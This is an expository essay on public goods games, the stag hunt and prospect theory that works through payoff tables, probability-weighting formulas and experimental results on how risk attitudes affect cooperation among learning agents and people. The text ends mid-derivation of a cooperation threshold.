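# Prospect theory, risk attitudes and the stability of cooperation among AI agents

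## Public goods games, prospect theory and three meanings of stability

In a public goods game, each member of a group has some money and either keeps it or pays it into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed multiplier, and everyone then receives an equal share, whether or not they paid in. Economists use the game in the laboratory to model goods like public radio, which anyone can enjoy without paying. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk, in 1979. In their model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

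Researchers who build groups of learning agents have begun to combine public goods games with prospect theory. An agent that dislikes risk, seeks it, or weighs losses above gains may hold to cooperation more or less firmly than one that only maximises its average payoff, depending on where the risk comes from. Working out which happens requires exact definitions of the game, the theory and the word "stable", which can mean at least three different things here.

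### The public goods game

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, write an agent's payoff as the sum of two parts. Suppose n agents start with c coins each, the multiplier is f, and k of the agents contribute. Then each agent receives

payoff = (f × c × k) / n + (c if the agent kept its coins, 0 if it contributed).

The left-hand part is the *shared payoff*, which is the agent's share of the multiplied pool, and the right-hand part is the *private payoff*, which is what the agent kept.

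Take four agents with 4 coins each and a multiplier of 2. An agent that contributes puts in 4 coins, which become 8 in the pool, and 2 of those 8 come back to it. What it earns in total also varies with what the other three do:

| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |

Keeping earns 2 coins more than contributing in every row. Game theorists say that keeping *dominates* contributing, because it does better whatever the other agents do. But if all four agents keep their coins, they end with 4 each instead of the 8 each they would have had if everyone had contributed.

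The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* (no date) gives the same case in dollars. With four players and a doubled pool, each dollar contributed returns fifty cents to the contributor. In general, an agent that contributes c gets back fc/n, for a net loss of c(1 − f/n), which is positive when f is less than n. The group as a whole gains (f − 1)c, which is positive when f is greater than 1. The dilemma therefore exists exactly when f is between 1 and n. In the coin example, the contributor loses 2 coins and the group gains 4. Orzan and colleagues also use values of f outside this range. When f is at or below 1, keeping the coins is best for the group as well, and when f is above n, contributing is best even for a selfish agent.

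The shared payoff differs from the *group reward*, which is the sum or average of all the agents' payoffs, so rewarding agents for one is not the same as rewarding them for the other. When three agents contribute and one keeps its coins, each agent's shared payoff is 6 coins, but the average payoff is 7 because it includes the coins the keeper held back. When nobody contributes, the shared payoff is zero and the average payoff is 4.

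### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, gave the standard account of a stable outcome in a game. A list of strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium if no player can raise their average payoff by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. In the four-agent game, universal keeping is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to contributing would drop from 4 coins to 2. Universal contribution is not an equilibrium, because a lone defector would rise from 8 coins to 10.

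The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player game with this structure. A prosecutor offers each of two suspects a deal for confessing, and each does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by four payoffs, T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. A public goods game with two agents, 4 coins each and a multiplier of 1.5, one of the cases Orzan and colleagues tabulate, fits this definition, with payoffs of 7, 6, 4 and 3.

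The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Neither player needs to predict what the other will do.

In the stag hunt, a hunter's attitude to risk can affect cooperation whenever the hunter doubts the partner. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 coins to each hunter, a hare is worth 2, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The best reply is to hunt whatever the partner hunts, so both matching outcomes are equilibria, and hunting stag together pays each hunter twice as much as hunting hare. The only reason to hunt hare is doubt about the partner, which makes hunting stag a gamble between 4 coins and nothing, while a hare is a certain 2.

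### Risk aversion, risk seeking and prospect theory

An agent can choose between 4 coins for certain and a fair coin toss that pays 8 coins or nothing. Both options average 4 coins, so a *risk-neutral* agent, which maximises its average payoff, is indifferent between them.

Suppose the agent instead maximises the average of x^β, where x is the payoff and the exponent β sets the shape of its *value function*, the rule that turns coins into subjective worth. With β = 0.5, the sure 4 coins are worth 2 and the toss is worth half the square root of 8, about 1.41. The agent takes the sure coins, and would swap the toss for any sure sum above 2 coins. This value function is concave, so each further coin adds less than the one before, and the agent is *risk-averse*. With β = 2, the sure coins are worth 16 and the toss 32. The function is now convex and the agent is *risk-seeking*, so it would turn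 down any sure sum below about 5.7 coins in favour of the toss.

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, this curvature fully determines an agent's attitude to risk. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed a different model because people's choices broke the standard theory's rules. Their first change was to apply the value function to gains and losses instead of total wealth. Standard theory treats a $20 bet as a choice between present wealth W and an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call this psychologically unrealistic because people think of winning $20 or losing $20. People count these gains and losses from a *reference point*, often the status quo. The reference point matters a great deal in the public goods game, where a lone contributor's 2 coins are a gain if the agent counts from zero and a loss of 2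 if it counts from the 4 coins it started with.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the model. They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford and had each of them choose, over three sessions, between gambles and series of sure amounts. Writing x for the distance from the reference point, they fitted

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

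The exponent of 0.88 makes the function slightly concave for gains and slightly convex for losses, so the tenth coin gained or lost matters less than the first. The multiplier of 2.25 is the coefficient of *loss aversion*, λ. A gain of 4 coins is worth about 3.4 on this scale and a loss of 4 coins about −7.6. The exponent and multiplier are medians across the 25 students.

Two of Tversky and Kahneman's problems show how much the reference point matters. In the first, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger amount. They judged the gambles equally good when the larger win was $112, which is $62 more than $50. The second problem added $70 to every fixed outcome, so nobody could lose anything. The worse outcome was now $50 in one gamble and $20 in the other. That was the same $30 difference as before, but the students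 wanted only $29 more at the top to make up for it. This change is easy to explain if the value curve has a kink at zero, but very hard to explain with a smooth curve over total wealth.

Their second departure from standard theory concerns probabilities. Before averaging, the model replaces each probability p with a weight,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains. For losses the formula is the same, with 0.69 in place of 0.61. Working it out gives:

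| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The formula overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. It describes the data reasonably well between 0.05 and 0.95. Outside that range, Tversky and Kahneman caution that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. Giving an artificial agent this function when its partners defect one time in a thousand therefore means using the formula outside the range Tversky and Kahneman supported.

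The value function and the weights together produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The students valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at $78, well under its average of $95, so they were risk-averse about likely gains. They were risk-seeking about likely losses, treating a 95% chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $84, so they would rather gamble than accept a certain loss of $90. When the chance was only 5%, both attitudes reversed. The students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equal to a sure loss of $8. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern.

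The same data are evidence against calling anyone simply "risk-averse". Students who were more cautious than others about gains tended to be slightly bolder about losses of similar probability. Students' attitudes to risk were almost uncorrelated between likely gains and unlikely losses, and between unlikely gains and likely losses. From this, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. An artificial agent that applies a single exponent to everything has such a trait by construction, and it resembles the agent of expected utility theory more than it resembles the students.

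An agent built from the median fitted parameters is slightly more averse to coin tosses that risk a loss than the students whose choices they were fitted to. For a coin toss that might lose $100, the median student wanted a possible win of $202, and across four stakes the ratio of win to loss ran from 1.9 to 2.4. With the median parameters, the formulas give a required ratio of about 2.7.

The original theory weighted each outcome's probability separately, so it could predict that an agent would prefer a plainly worse option. The 1992 version, *cumulative* prospect theory, ranks the outcomes first, which matters for games with many players. The weight on a gain is then w(chance of doing at least this well) minus w(chance of doing strictly better). Suppose a contributor in the four-agent game measures gains from zero and thinks it equally likely that none, one, two or three of the others will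 contribute. Its possible payoffs are 2, 4, 6 and 8 coins, each with probability 0.25, and their weights are 0.43, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.29. The best and worst payoffs get more weight than their probabilities, especially the worst, and the middle two get less. The ranking also guarantees that the agent respects *stochastic dominance*, meaning that it prefers one option to another if the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some.

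### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent starts without a theory of the game. As Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, set out the cycle, the agent observes a situation, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next situation. Over many rounds it adjusts its *policy*, the probabilities with which it picks each action, so as to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Some algorithms estimate how much reward each action leads to in the long run and usually take the best one. Others make an action more probable whenever it brings more reward than usual. (Researchers in this field also use the phrase "value function", for the expected sum of future rewards. It has nothing to do with the curve in prospect theory.)

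All of this assumes that reward is a single number. A public goods game has two payoffs, one shared and one private, and a designer may want the agent to treat them differently. *Scalarisation* is the rule that combines several reward components into the one number the agent maximises. In the four-agent example, a lone keeper receives a shared payoff of 6 and a private payoff of 4. Adding them gives a reward of 10, as in the ordinary game. If the rule instead raises the shared payoff to a power before adding, or puts a weight on one component, the agent learns a different game, even though the payoffs in coins are the same.

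### What "stable" can mean

Sometimes stable cooperation means that cooperating is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by deviating alone once everyone cooperates. Joint stag hunting is an equilibrium, but universal contribution in a single-round public goods game is not. Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that agents weight payoffs by their probabilities. Waldner and colleagues, drawing on a dissertation by Leclerc, explain that the nonlinearities in prospect theory can leave a game with no equilibrium. Leclerc restores equilibrium in finite games where everyone moves at once by treating a randomised strategy as what the other players believe about an agent, rather than as a lottery the agent chooses to play. At least when each agent's reference point is the outcome it expects in equilibrium, the existence problem arises only with randomised play, and the equilibria in which every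 agent picks one action are the same as Nash's.

An outcome can pass the equilibrium test and still be one that few agents would dare to aim for, so researchers also ask how sure of its partner an agent has to be. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, derive the *cooperation threshold* of the stag hunt. Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability q. Hunting stag then pays on average q times the stag payoff plus (1 − q) times the payoff of a stranded stag hunter, while hare pays the same regardless. The two are equal when

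q = (hare − stranded) / (stag − stranded).

Cooperation is more robust when the threshold is lower. With payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, the threshold is one half. Raising the payoff for hunting hare from 2 to 3 raises the threshold to three quarters, without changing either equilibrium.

Game theorists use a related term, *risk dominance*, for the equilibrium that is safer under doubt. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains it by the worst case, in which a hare hunter still has a hare. This is a useful approximation, but under the usual criterion, due to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, hare is risk-dominant in a symmetric two-player game only if the threshold is above one half. With a hare worth 1, the threshold is one quarter, so stag is risk-dominant even though hare has the better worst case.

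When agents interact repeatedly, patience can support cooperation in place of confidence. An agent that keeps its coins while the other three contribute gains 2 coins in that round, but if the others respond by keeping theirs, it is worse off in every later round. Contributing is better for the agent if it gives later rounds enough weight for those losses to outweigh the 2 coins. The minimum weight needed is again a threshold, and cooperation is more stable when that threshold is low.

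Neither test accounts for how agents behave while they are learning. They try actions at random to find out what happens, and they revise their policies while their partners are revising theirs. Suppose that in a stag hunt a hare is worth 3.8, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Joint stag hunting is an equilibrium. But if one hunter's partner tries hare on one hunt in ten, hunting stag yields an average of only 3.6, and a learner that follows its rewards will switch to hare.

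Ganguly and colleagues study this kind of failure, and count cooperation as retained only if an agent's probability of cooperating stays at or above the threshold for a whole stretch of learning. They point out that agents have the weakest evidence about which choice is better when the average payoffs are close. In the game with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, if the partner hunts stag 60% of the time, stag is better by 0.4 coins on average, but a single stag hunt returns either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of about 2. A learner needs about 24 stag hunts before the standard error of its average return even falls to 0.4 coins, and by then the partner's policy has probably changed. If a bad run pushes the pair below the threshold, hare becomes the better choice, and each agent learns to hunt it more often, which gives the other more reason to do the same.

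Ganguly and colleagues call this collapse irreversible for a risk-neutral learner, but their formula supports a weaker claim. In it, the margin above the threshold shrinks exponentially towards zero without reaching it, so only bad luck can take the learner below the threshold. Cooperation would become worthwhile again if the partner somehow went back to hunting stag often enough.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe another source of fragility. Some algorithms have agents estimate the game's payoffs and compute a Nash equilibrium from the estimates. An arbitrarily small error in an estimate can make the computed equilibrium jump to a quite different strategy. They therefore test their agents both in self-play and in cross-play, where agents play with partners they did not train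 with. The agents that relied on Nash equilibria were substantially less robust in cross-play than agents whose strategies change smoothly with the estimates.

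## Value functions over total payoff in a single round

An agent that cares only about how many coins it ends up with will keep its coins in a single round of the public goods game, however cautious or daring it is. In the four-agent game, keeping always pays 2 coins more than contributing. A value function can stretch or shrink that gap, but it can't make contributing the better choice as long as the agent prefers more coins to fewer.

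### Why the shape of the curve makes no difference

Let v be any value function that rises with total payoff, and let p_k be the agent's probability that exactly k of the others contribute. The advantage of keeping over contributing is

sum over k of p_k × [ v(fck/n + c) − v(fc(k + 1)/n) ].

In every bracket the first payoff exceeds the second by c(1 − f/n), which is positive whenever f is below n. Since v is increasing, every bracket is positive, and so is their average. The proof requires only that v is increasing and that the agent's own choice doesn't change the probabilities. The second assumption fails once the game repeats and the others can respond. The same proof covers the prisoner's dilemma.

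In the four-agent game the advantage of keeping works out as follows, for three values of the exponent β:

| Others who contribute | β = 0.5 (risk-averse) | β = 1 (risk-neutral) | β = 2 (risk-seeking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 36 |

The columns are on different scales, so only the sign and the trend within a column are meaningful. Contributing lowers the value for both agents no matter how many others contribute, so neither ever has a reason to do it. The reduction is largest for the risk-averse agent when nobody else contributes, and for the risk-seeking agent when everybody else does.

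### Probability weighting and dominated actions

Cumulative prospect theory transforms the probabilities as well as the payoffs, but it respects stochastic dominance, so keeping is still the best choice. Whatever an agent believes about the others, keeping gives it at least as good a chance as contributing of reaching any given payoff level, and a better chance of reaching some.

Metzger and Rieger (2019) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*. They find that a player following cumulative prospect theory may choose an action that another action beats in every case, while a player following the 1979 theory never does.

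Metzger and Rieger's counterexample has a player called Sally, whose reference point is 7. One action pays her 5 for certain. The other pays 6 or 7, depending on her opponent, who picks each option half the time. Metzger and Rieger give each half chance a weight of 0.354. The sure 5 is entirely below the reference point, so its weights add up to one and Sally values it at 5. The other action always pays more, but it straddles the reference point, so its weights add up to only 0.71 and she values it at about 4.6.

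The missing weight leads Sally to the wrong choice only because her value function assigns 7, rather than zero, to the reference point. In the function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, an outcome at the reference point is worth zero, so its weight doesn't matter. If Sally values each payoff at its distance from 7, the sure 5 is worth −2 and the better action is worth −0.35, so she chooses correctly. The counterexample is therefore a problem for anyone who feeds raw rewards into the weighting formula without first subtracting the reference point, but not for the standard theory. Metzger and Rieger prove that even in their broader framework, the problem disappears when all outcomes are gains or all are losses, as they are in the four-agent game if agents count from zero. In *On prospects and games*, Rindone, Greco and Di Gaetano also find that dominant strategies remain dominant under prospect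 theory in games with two players and two strategies each.

Curvature can undo a weaker kind of dominance, in which a mix of actions beats another action on average. In another of Metzger and Rieger's examples, one action yields 3 or 0 depending on the opponent's move, a second yields 0 or 3, and a third always yields 1. Tossing a coin between the first two averages 1.5 whatever the opponent does, so it beats the third on average. An agent with β = 0.5 still takes the sure 1, because it values the coin toss at only 0.87. (The break-even exponent is 0.63.) This is ordinary risk aversion, and an expected-utility agent would do the same. It cannot change the choice in the public goods game, because keeping beats contributing whatever the others do, without any mixing.

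### Two ways to break the result

The result can fail under the 1979 theory, which weights each probability separately. Suppose the other three agents keep their coins, and the multiplier f is equally likely to be any of twenty values from 2.0 to 3.9. If the fourth agent contributes, it ends with f coins. If it keeps, it has 4 for certain. With the 1992 weighting formula, each 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, and the twenty weights add up to about 2.6. An agent that values coins at face value then scores contributing at about 7.8 and keeping at 4, so it contributes even though keeping pays more in all twenty cases.

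The mistake comes from counting the 4 coins as one outcome but the contributor's payoffs as twenty. Metzger and Rieger avoid it by having the agent weight events (the opponents' actions and the results of chance) instead of payoffs. Both actions then face the same twenty events with the same weights, so dominance holds, and keeping the coins scores about 10.5. A designer who uses the 1979 theory therefore has to say whether the code weights events or payoffs.

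The result fails more thoroughly when the reference point depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose the other three contribute, and an agent measures its gain from 4 coins if it contributes but from 8 if it keeps its coins, perhaps because it holds itself to a higher standard when it free-rides. Contributing then gives a gain of 4 and keeping a gain of 2, so the agent contributes.

If the reference point moves with the agent's choice, there may be no best choice. Metzger and Rieger describe an agent choosing between a sure payoff of 1 and a sure payoff of 2. Its reference point is 2 if it takes the 2 for certain, and 1 if there is any chance of its taking the 1. Taking the 2 for certain therefore gives it no gain, while taking the 2 with 99% probability and the 1 otherwise gives it an average value of 0.99. Raising the probability further increases the average value, as long as the probability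 stays below 100%.

Metzger and Rieger set such cases aside and concentrate on fixed reference points, but *On Loss Aversion in Bimatrix Games* argues that a player's reference point should depend on its own strategy and its opponents' strategies, because Tversky and Kahneman's idea of a frame already included the decision-maker's acts. If so, the dominance result covers only agents whose designers fixed the reference point in advance.

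It also covers only agents that value the total payoff. In *Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025), agents can separately misjudge the cost and the benefit of contributing, and an agent that perceives a benefit larger than the cost contributes regardless of what the others do.

### When the multiplier is random

Agents face risk in the game if they must choose before they know the multiplier. In each possible state, contributing still yields c(1 − f/n) less than keeping. If f is below n in every state, keeping gives the higher payoff in every state, and the earlier proof still holds when we average over the states. Risk attitude can therefore matter only if at least one possible multiplier exceeds n, however widely the multipliers vary.

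In the earlier example of four agents with 4 coins each, suppose three contribute and the multiplier is equally likely to be 0 or some high value. When it is 0, the fourth agent ends with nothing if it contributed and with 4 coins if it kept them.

| High multiplier | Action | Payoffs | Average | Value at β = 2 | Value at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Contribute | 0 or 28 | 14 | 392 | 2.65 |
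| 7 | Keep | 4 or 25 | 14.5 | 320.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | Contribute | 0 or 40 | 20 | 800 | 3.16 |
| 10 | Keep | 4 or 34 | 19 | 586 | 3.92 |

When the high multiplier is 7, the risk-neutral agent keeps its coins and the risk-seeking agent contributes. When it is 10, the risk-neutral agent contributes, but the risk-averse agent still keeps its coins.

A contribution in this game is effectively a side bet. With a high multiplier of 7, the contributor loses 4 coins in the bad state and gains 3 in the good one. The bet is the reverse of insurance, because the contributor wins when the others' contributions have already made it rich and loses when it is poor. This makes the bet especially unattractive to a risk-averse agent.

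The effect on stability depends on how strong the taste for risk is. An agent with β = 2 prefers to contribute to the 0-or-7 game whatever the others do, so universal contribution is the only equilibrium among four such agents. At β = 1.15, the agent's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other three contribute, contributing is worth 23.1 to it and keeping is worth 22.7. If none of them contribute, contributing is worth 4.7 and keeping is worth 4.9. With four such agents, universal contribution and universal keeping are both equilibria, which makes the game similar to a stag hunt.

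Risk aversion can also create a dilemma where risk-neutral agents have none. In the 0-or-10 game, the average multiplier is 5, which is more than the number of agents, so a risk-neutral agent contributes out of self-interest. An agent with β = 0.5 keeps its coins whatever the others do, even though it values everyone contributing at 3.16 and nobody contributing at 2. Four such agents end with 4 coins each, whereas they would average 20 each if they all contributed. *Noncooperative Games With Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (2025) proposes a "Price of Irrationality" to quantify losses from prospect-theory behaviour in games with uncertain payoffs, and proves that such games still have equilibria.

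Probability weighting also affects the choice. With the classic exponent of 0.88 and unweighted probabilities, an agent in the 0-or-10 game is almost indifferent: contributing is worth 12.85 and keeping 12.83. The 1992 weighting formula gives a 50% chance of a gain a weight of 0.42. This cuts the value of contributing to 10.8 and the value of keeping to 11.3, so the agent keeps.

Changing the units alters none of these choices. If the designer counts in hundredths of a coin, every payoff is 100 times larger and every value is 100^β times larger, so the ranking stays the same. Adding a fixed sum, however, can change a choice. If the agent with β = 0.5 gets an extra 100 coins whatever happens, it contributes in the 0-or-10 game (10.92 against 10.89), because a 4-coin loss now lowers the value very little.

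Risk can instead lead a risk-averse agent to contribute if it falls on the coins the agent keeps. Suppose the multiplier is fixed at 3, nobody else contributes, and kept coins either vanish or double with equal chance. Contributing then gives a sure 3 coins, while keeping gives 0 or 8. The risk-neutral agent keeps, since keeping gives 4 coins on average. The agent with β = 0.5 contributes, since it values the sure 3 coins at 1.73 and the gamble at 1.41. If the other three contribute, the agent with β = 0.5 keeps too, because it still gets a share of the pool if its own coins vanish.

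### Experiments with risky returns

Economists have tested people in fixed and random versions of the game, with the same average multiplier in each. They usually report the return per coin, f/n, which each member gets back for every coin anyone contributes. The dilemma exists when this return is between 1/n and 1.

Levati and Morone (2013), in *Voluntary Contributions with Risky and Uncertain Marginal Returns*, show that the effect of risk depends on the exact returns. In the 2009 working paper, they put students at the University of Jena into fixed pairs for ten rounds, with 100 units of experimental money per round and 48 students in each version of the game. In the first version, the return was always 0.75. In the second, it was 0.6 or 0.9 with equal chance. In the third, students knew that the colour of a ball drawn from an animated bingo cage would set the return at 0.6 or 0.9. They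 could see red and blue balls tumbling in the cage but didn't know how many there were of each colour. Average contributions were 70.2, 68.8 and 65.5 respectively, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

An earlier experiment by Levati, Morone and Fiore gave a very different result. The average return was again 0.75, but the risky version paid 0.4 or 1.1. Contributions averaged 78.1 with the certain return and 40.8 with the risky one.

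Levati and Morone attribute the difference to the worst case. If both partners contribute everything at a return of 0.4, each ends with 80, less than the 100 they started with. At 0.6, each ends with 120. But the newer experiment raised the lowest return, narrowed the spread and brought the highest return below 1 all at once, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

Levati and Morone report that Dickinson (1998) had groups of five play with a certain return of 0.5, or with a 70% chance of 0.714 and a 30% chance of nothing. Gangadharan and Nemes (2009), in *Experimental Analysis of Risk and Uncertainty in Provisioning Private and Public Goods*, compared a certain return of 0.3 with an even chance of 0 or 0.6. Contributions fell under risk in both experiments, even though the higher possible return was below 1. This is evidence against a return above 1 as the cause, and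 is consistent with people being reluctant to contribute to a pool that might leave the whole group worse off.

Théroude and Zylbersztejn (2020), in *Cooperation in a risky world*, tested a case where even the low return is good for the group. In their 2017 working paper, 212 students in Lyon played in groups of four, with 10 units each. The return was either a certain 0.4 or an equal chance of 0.3 or 0.5. In some risky groups a single draw applied to everyone, and in others each member got a separate draw. In a one-off game, the students contributed 3.60 units with the certain return, 4.26 with the shared draw and 4.06 with separate draws. These differences weren't significant.

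The students then played ten more rounds. Contributions started at around 40% of the endowment in all three versions and fell to around 10%. With the shared draw, they stayed up for the first three rounds before falling as in the other two. Théroude and Zylbersztejn put little weight on this delay, and they found that good or bad luck in past draws didn't affect later contributions.

Théroude and Zylbersztejn cite an earlier result that conflicts with their own. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2014) used the same returns of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in groups of four and found that risk lowered contributions. In their experiment the returns varied within a group, so one member's bad luck meant another's good luck. Théroude and Zylbersztejn suspect that this competition lowered contributions. That's plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways too. Fischbacher and colleagues had each person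 play several versions of the game, while each of the Lyon students played only one.

| Experiment | Group size | Certain return | Risky return | Contributions under risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickinson | 5 | 0.5 | 0 or 0.714 | Lower |
| Gangadharan and Nemes | not stated | 0.3 | 0 or 0.6 | Lower |
| Levati, Morone and Fiore | 2 | 0.75 | 0.4 or 1.1 | 41 instead of 78, out of 100 |
| Levati and Morone | 2 | 0.75 | 0.6 or 0.9 | 69 instead of 70, out of 100 |
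| Fischbacher and colleagues | 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 or 0.5, varying within the group | Lower |
| Théroude and Zylbersztejn | 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 or 0.5 | 4.1 or 4.3 instead of 3.6, out of 10 |

### What risk aversion can and cannot explain

Some of these researchers attributed the drop in contributions to risk aversion. Dickinson proved that, under a concave utility function, a guaranteed return favours contributions more than a risky return with the same average. But risk aversion can lower contributions only among people who have a reason to contribute other than their own total payoff. A player who cares only about that payoff would contribute nothing in either version of Dickinson's game, because that is the dominant strategy. The same is true of every experiment in the table except the one with a return of 1.1, where a selfish player whose partner contributed everything would still need an exponent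 of about 3.8 to contribute everything too.

One such reason is a wish to match what others do. In Levati and Morone's data, each extra unit a student's partner contributed was associated with the student contributing 0.25 to 0.46 more units in the next round. People who match others may be comparing both players contributing with both keeping, and risk does affect that comparison. Each player has 100 if both keep. If both contribute, each gets 150 at the certain return, 120 or 180 with the narrow gamble, and 80 or 220 with the wide one.

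An agent with β = 0.5 would value the narrow gamble the same as a sure 148 and the wide one only slightly less, at 141. An agent with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, measuring gains and losses from 100, would value them at about 144 and 120. Its loss aversion barely affects the narrow gamble but removes most of the wide one's appeal, and the students responded to the two gambles in much the same way. Levati and Morone think loss aversion is a likelier explanation than risk aversion, and these numbers support them. Loss aversion alone wouldn't stop a person who was sure of their partner from cooperating, because 120 is still more than 100, but it leaves a smaller margin to offset the risk that the partner keeps everything.

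People's choices depend on where the risk falls, as do those of the agents in the examples above. When Gangadharan and Nemes made the return on the private good uncertain, their subjects shifted toward the public good, whose return depended on the other players. Contributions also rose when subjects could reduce the uncertainty.

*On the Impact of Risky Private and Public Returns* (2019) separates what a contribution earns for the contributor from what it earns for others. Risk lowered contributions when the two returns were independent or rose and fell together. Contributions were more stable when one return was high whenever the other was low, an arrangement that limits the damage in the worst case. Subjects responded particularly to risk in the return to others. A value function over an agent's own total payoff can't produce that response, because it doesn't include the return to others.

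### Measured risk attitudes as a predictor

If risk aversion held people back, more risk-averse people should contribute less. The experiment with Fiore provided some support for this. The researchers estimated each person's risk aversion from their bids in auctions for lotteries, and people who bid as if they were risk-averse tended to contribute less.

Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2015), in *The role of beliefs, trust, and risk*, found that people's risk preferences didn't systematically explain how much they contributed. People who were more trusting, or who expected others to contribute more, tended to contribute more themselves. The study used paid tasks to measure risk preferences, trust and beliefs about others' contributions.

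The two findings may not conflict. The experiment with Fiore included a random return that could exceed 1, so contributing was partly a bet on the return, and attitudes to lotteries could affect that choice. Kocher and colleagues describe contributing as a decision under strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what other people will do. A person's attitude to lotteries may be a poor guide to how they handle that kind of doubt. Among the students Tversky and Kahneman studied, attitudes to some lotteries didn't always predict attitudes to others.

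Théroude and Zylbersztejn's sample provides similar evidence. A week before the main session, each student could stake any part of 100 units on a gamble with an equal chance of returning 2.5 times the stake or nothing. A risk-neutral person would stake everything, since the gamble returns 1.25 times the stake on average. About four in five students staked less than the full amount, and the average stake in each version of the game was between 51 and 57 units. In the main session, this mostly risk-averse group contributed no less when the return was risky.

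Dominance doesn't determine the best choice in *threshold* games, where the pool pays out only if contributions reach a target. One agent's contribution may decide whether the target is reached, so attitudes to risk could well matter. *The role of risk aversion in public goods dilemmas with environmental uncertainty* (2019) looked for this effect in the laboratory, but found that subjects were indifferent to changes in how uncertain the game was.

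### Cooperation from a different way of reasoning

People contribute a good deal in games where maximizing any increasing value function over their own payoff would mean contributing nothing. Capraro (2013), in *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, concludes that an explanation should not start with changing the value function. He argues that replacing expected utility with cumulative prospect theory usually makes only a quantitative difference to a prediction, whereas going from nobody contributing to many people contributing is a qualitative change.

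Capraro's alternative, for anonymous games played once, is the *cooperative equilibrium*. Each player imagines how the game would go if the players formed various coalitions, and forecasts their expected gain under each coalition structure. They pick the structure with the highest forecast, then play an equilibrium of a restricted version of the game that allows only strategies giving every player at least the forecast amount.

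Suppose, in the four-agent game, that the best forecast is worth 5 coins to each agent. If every agent contributes with probability q, each ends with 4 + 4q coins on average, so the restriction requires q to be at least a quarter. Each agent would like to contribute less, but the restricted game rules out any cut that would push the others under 5 coins, so the agents contribute a quarter of the time. A risk-neutral agent would contribute just as often, because the contributions result from the restriction and don't depend on the curve.

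The theory makes testable predictions. In public goods games, contributions should rise with the return per coin. They should fall as the group grows, then rise again once it is large enough. Capraro computes these predictions with ordinary expected utility, though he also works out a full version of the theory with cumulative prospect theory and proves that every finite game has a cooperative equilibrium under it. For an agent designer, the weak point is the restriction, because a selfish agent that could get away with contributing less than a quarter of the time would do so, and the theory assumes that it won't.

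## Uncertainty about whether others will cooperate

An agent's doubts about the others can change its choice in the stag hunt, but not in the single-round public goods game. In the stag hunt, each hunter gets 4 coins if both hunt the stag, 2 for hunting a hare and nothing for hunting the stag alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt* that the rational choice depends on what each hunter believes the other will do. Cooperating is the risky choice, so an agent's attitude to risk directly affects whether it cooperates.

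### The cooperation threshold with a curved value function

Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability q. An agent with the value function x^β values stag at q × 4^β, because a stranded hunter's payoff of zero adds nothing, and it values hare at 2^β. The two are equal when

q = 2^β / 4^β = (1/2)^β.

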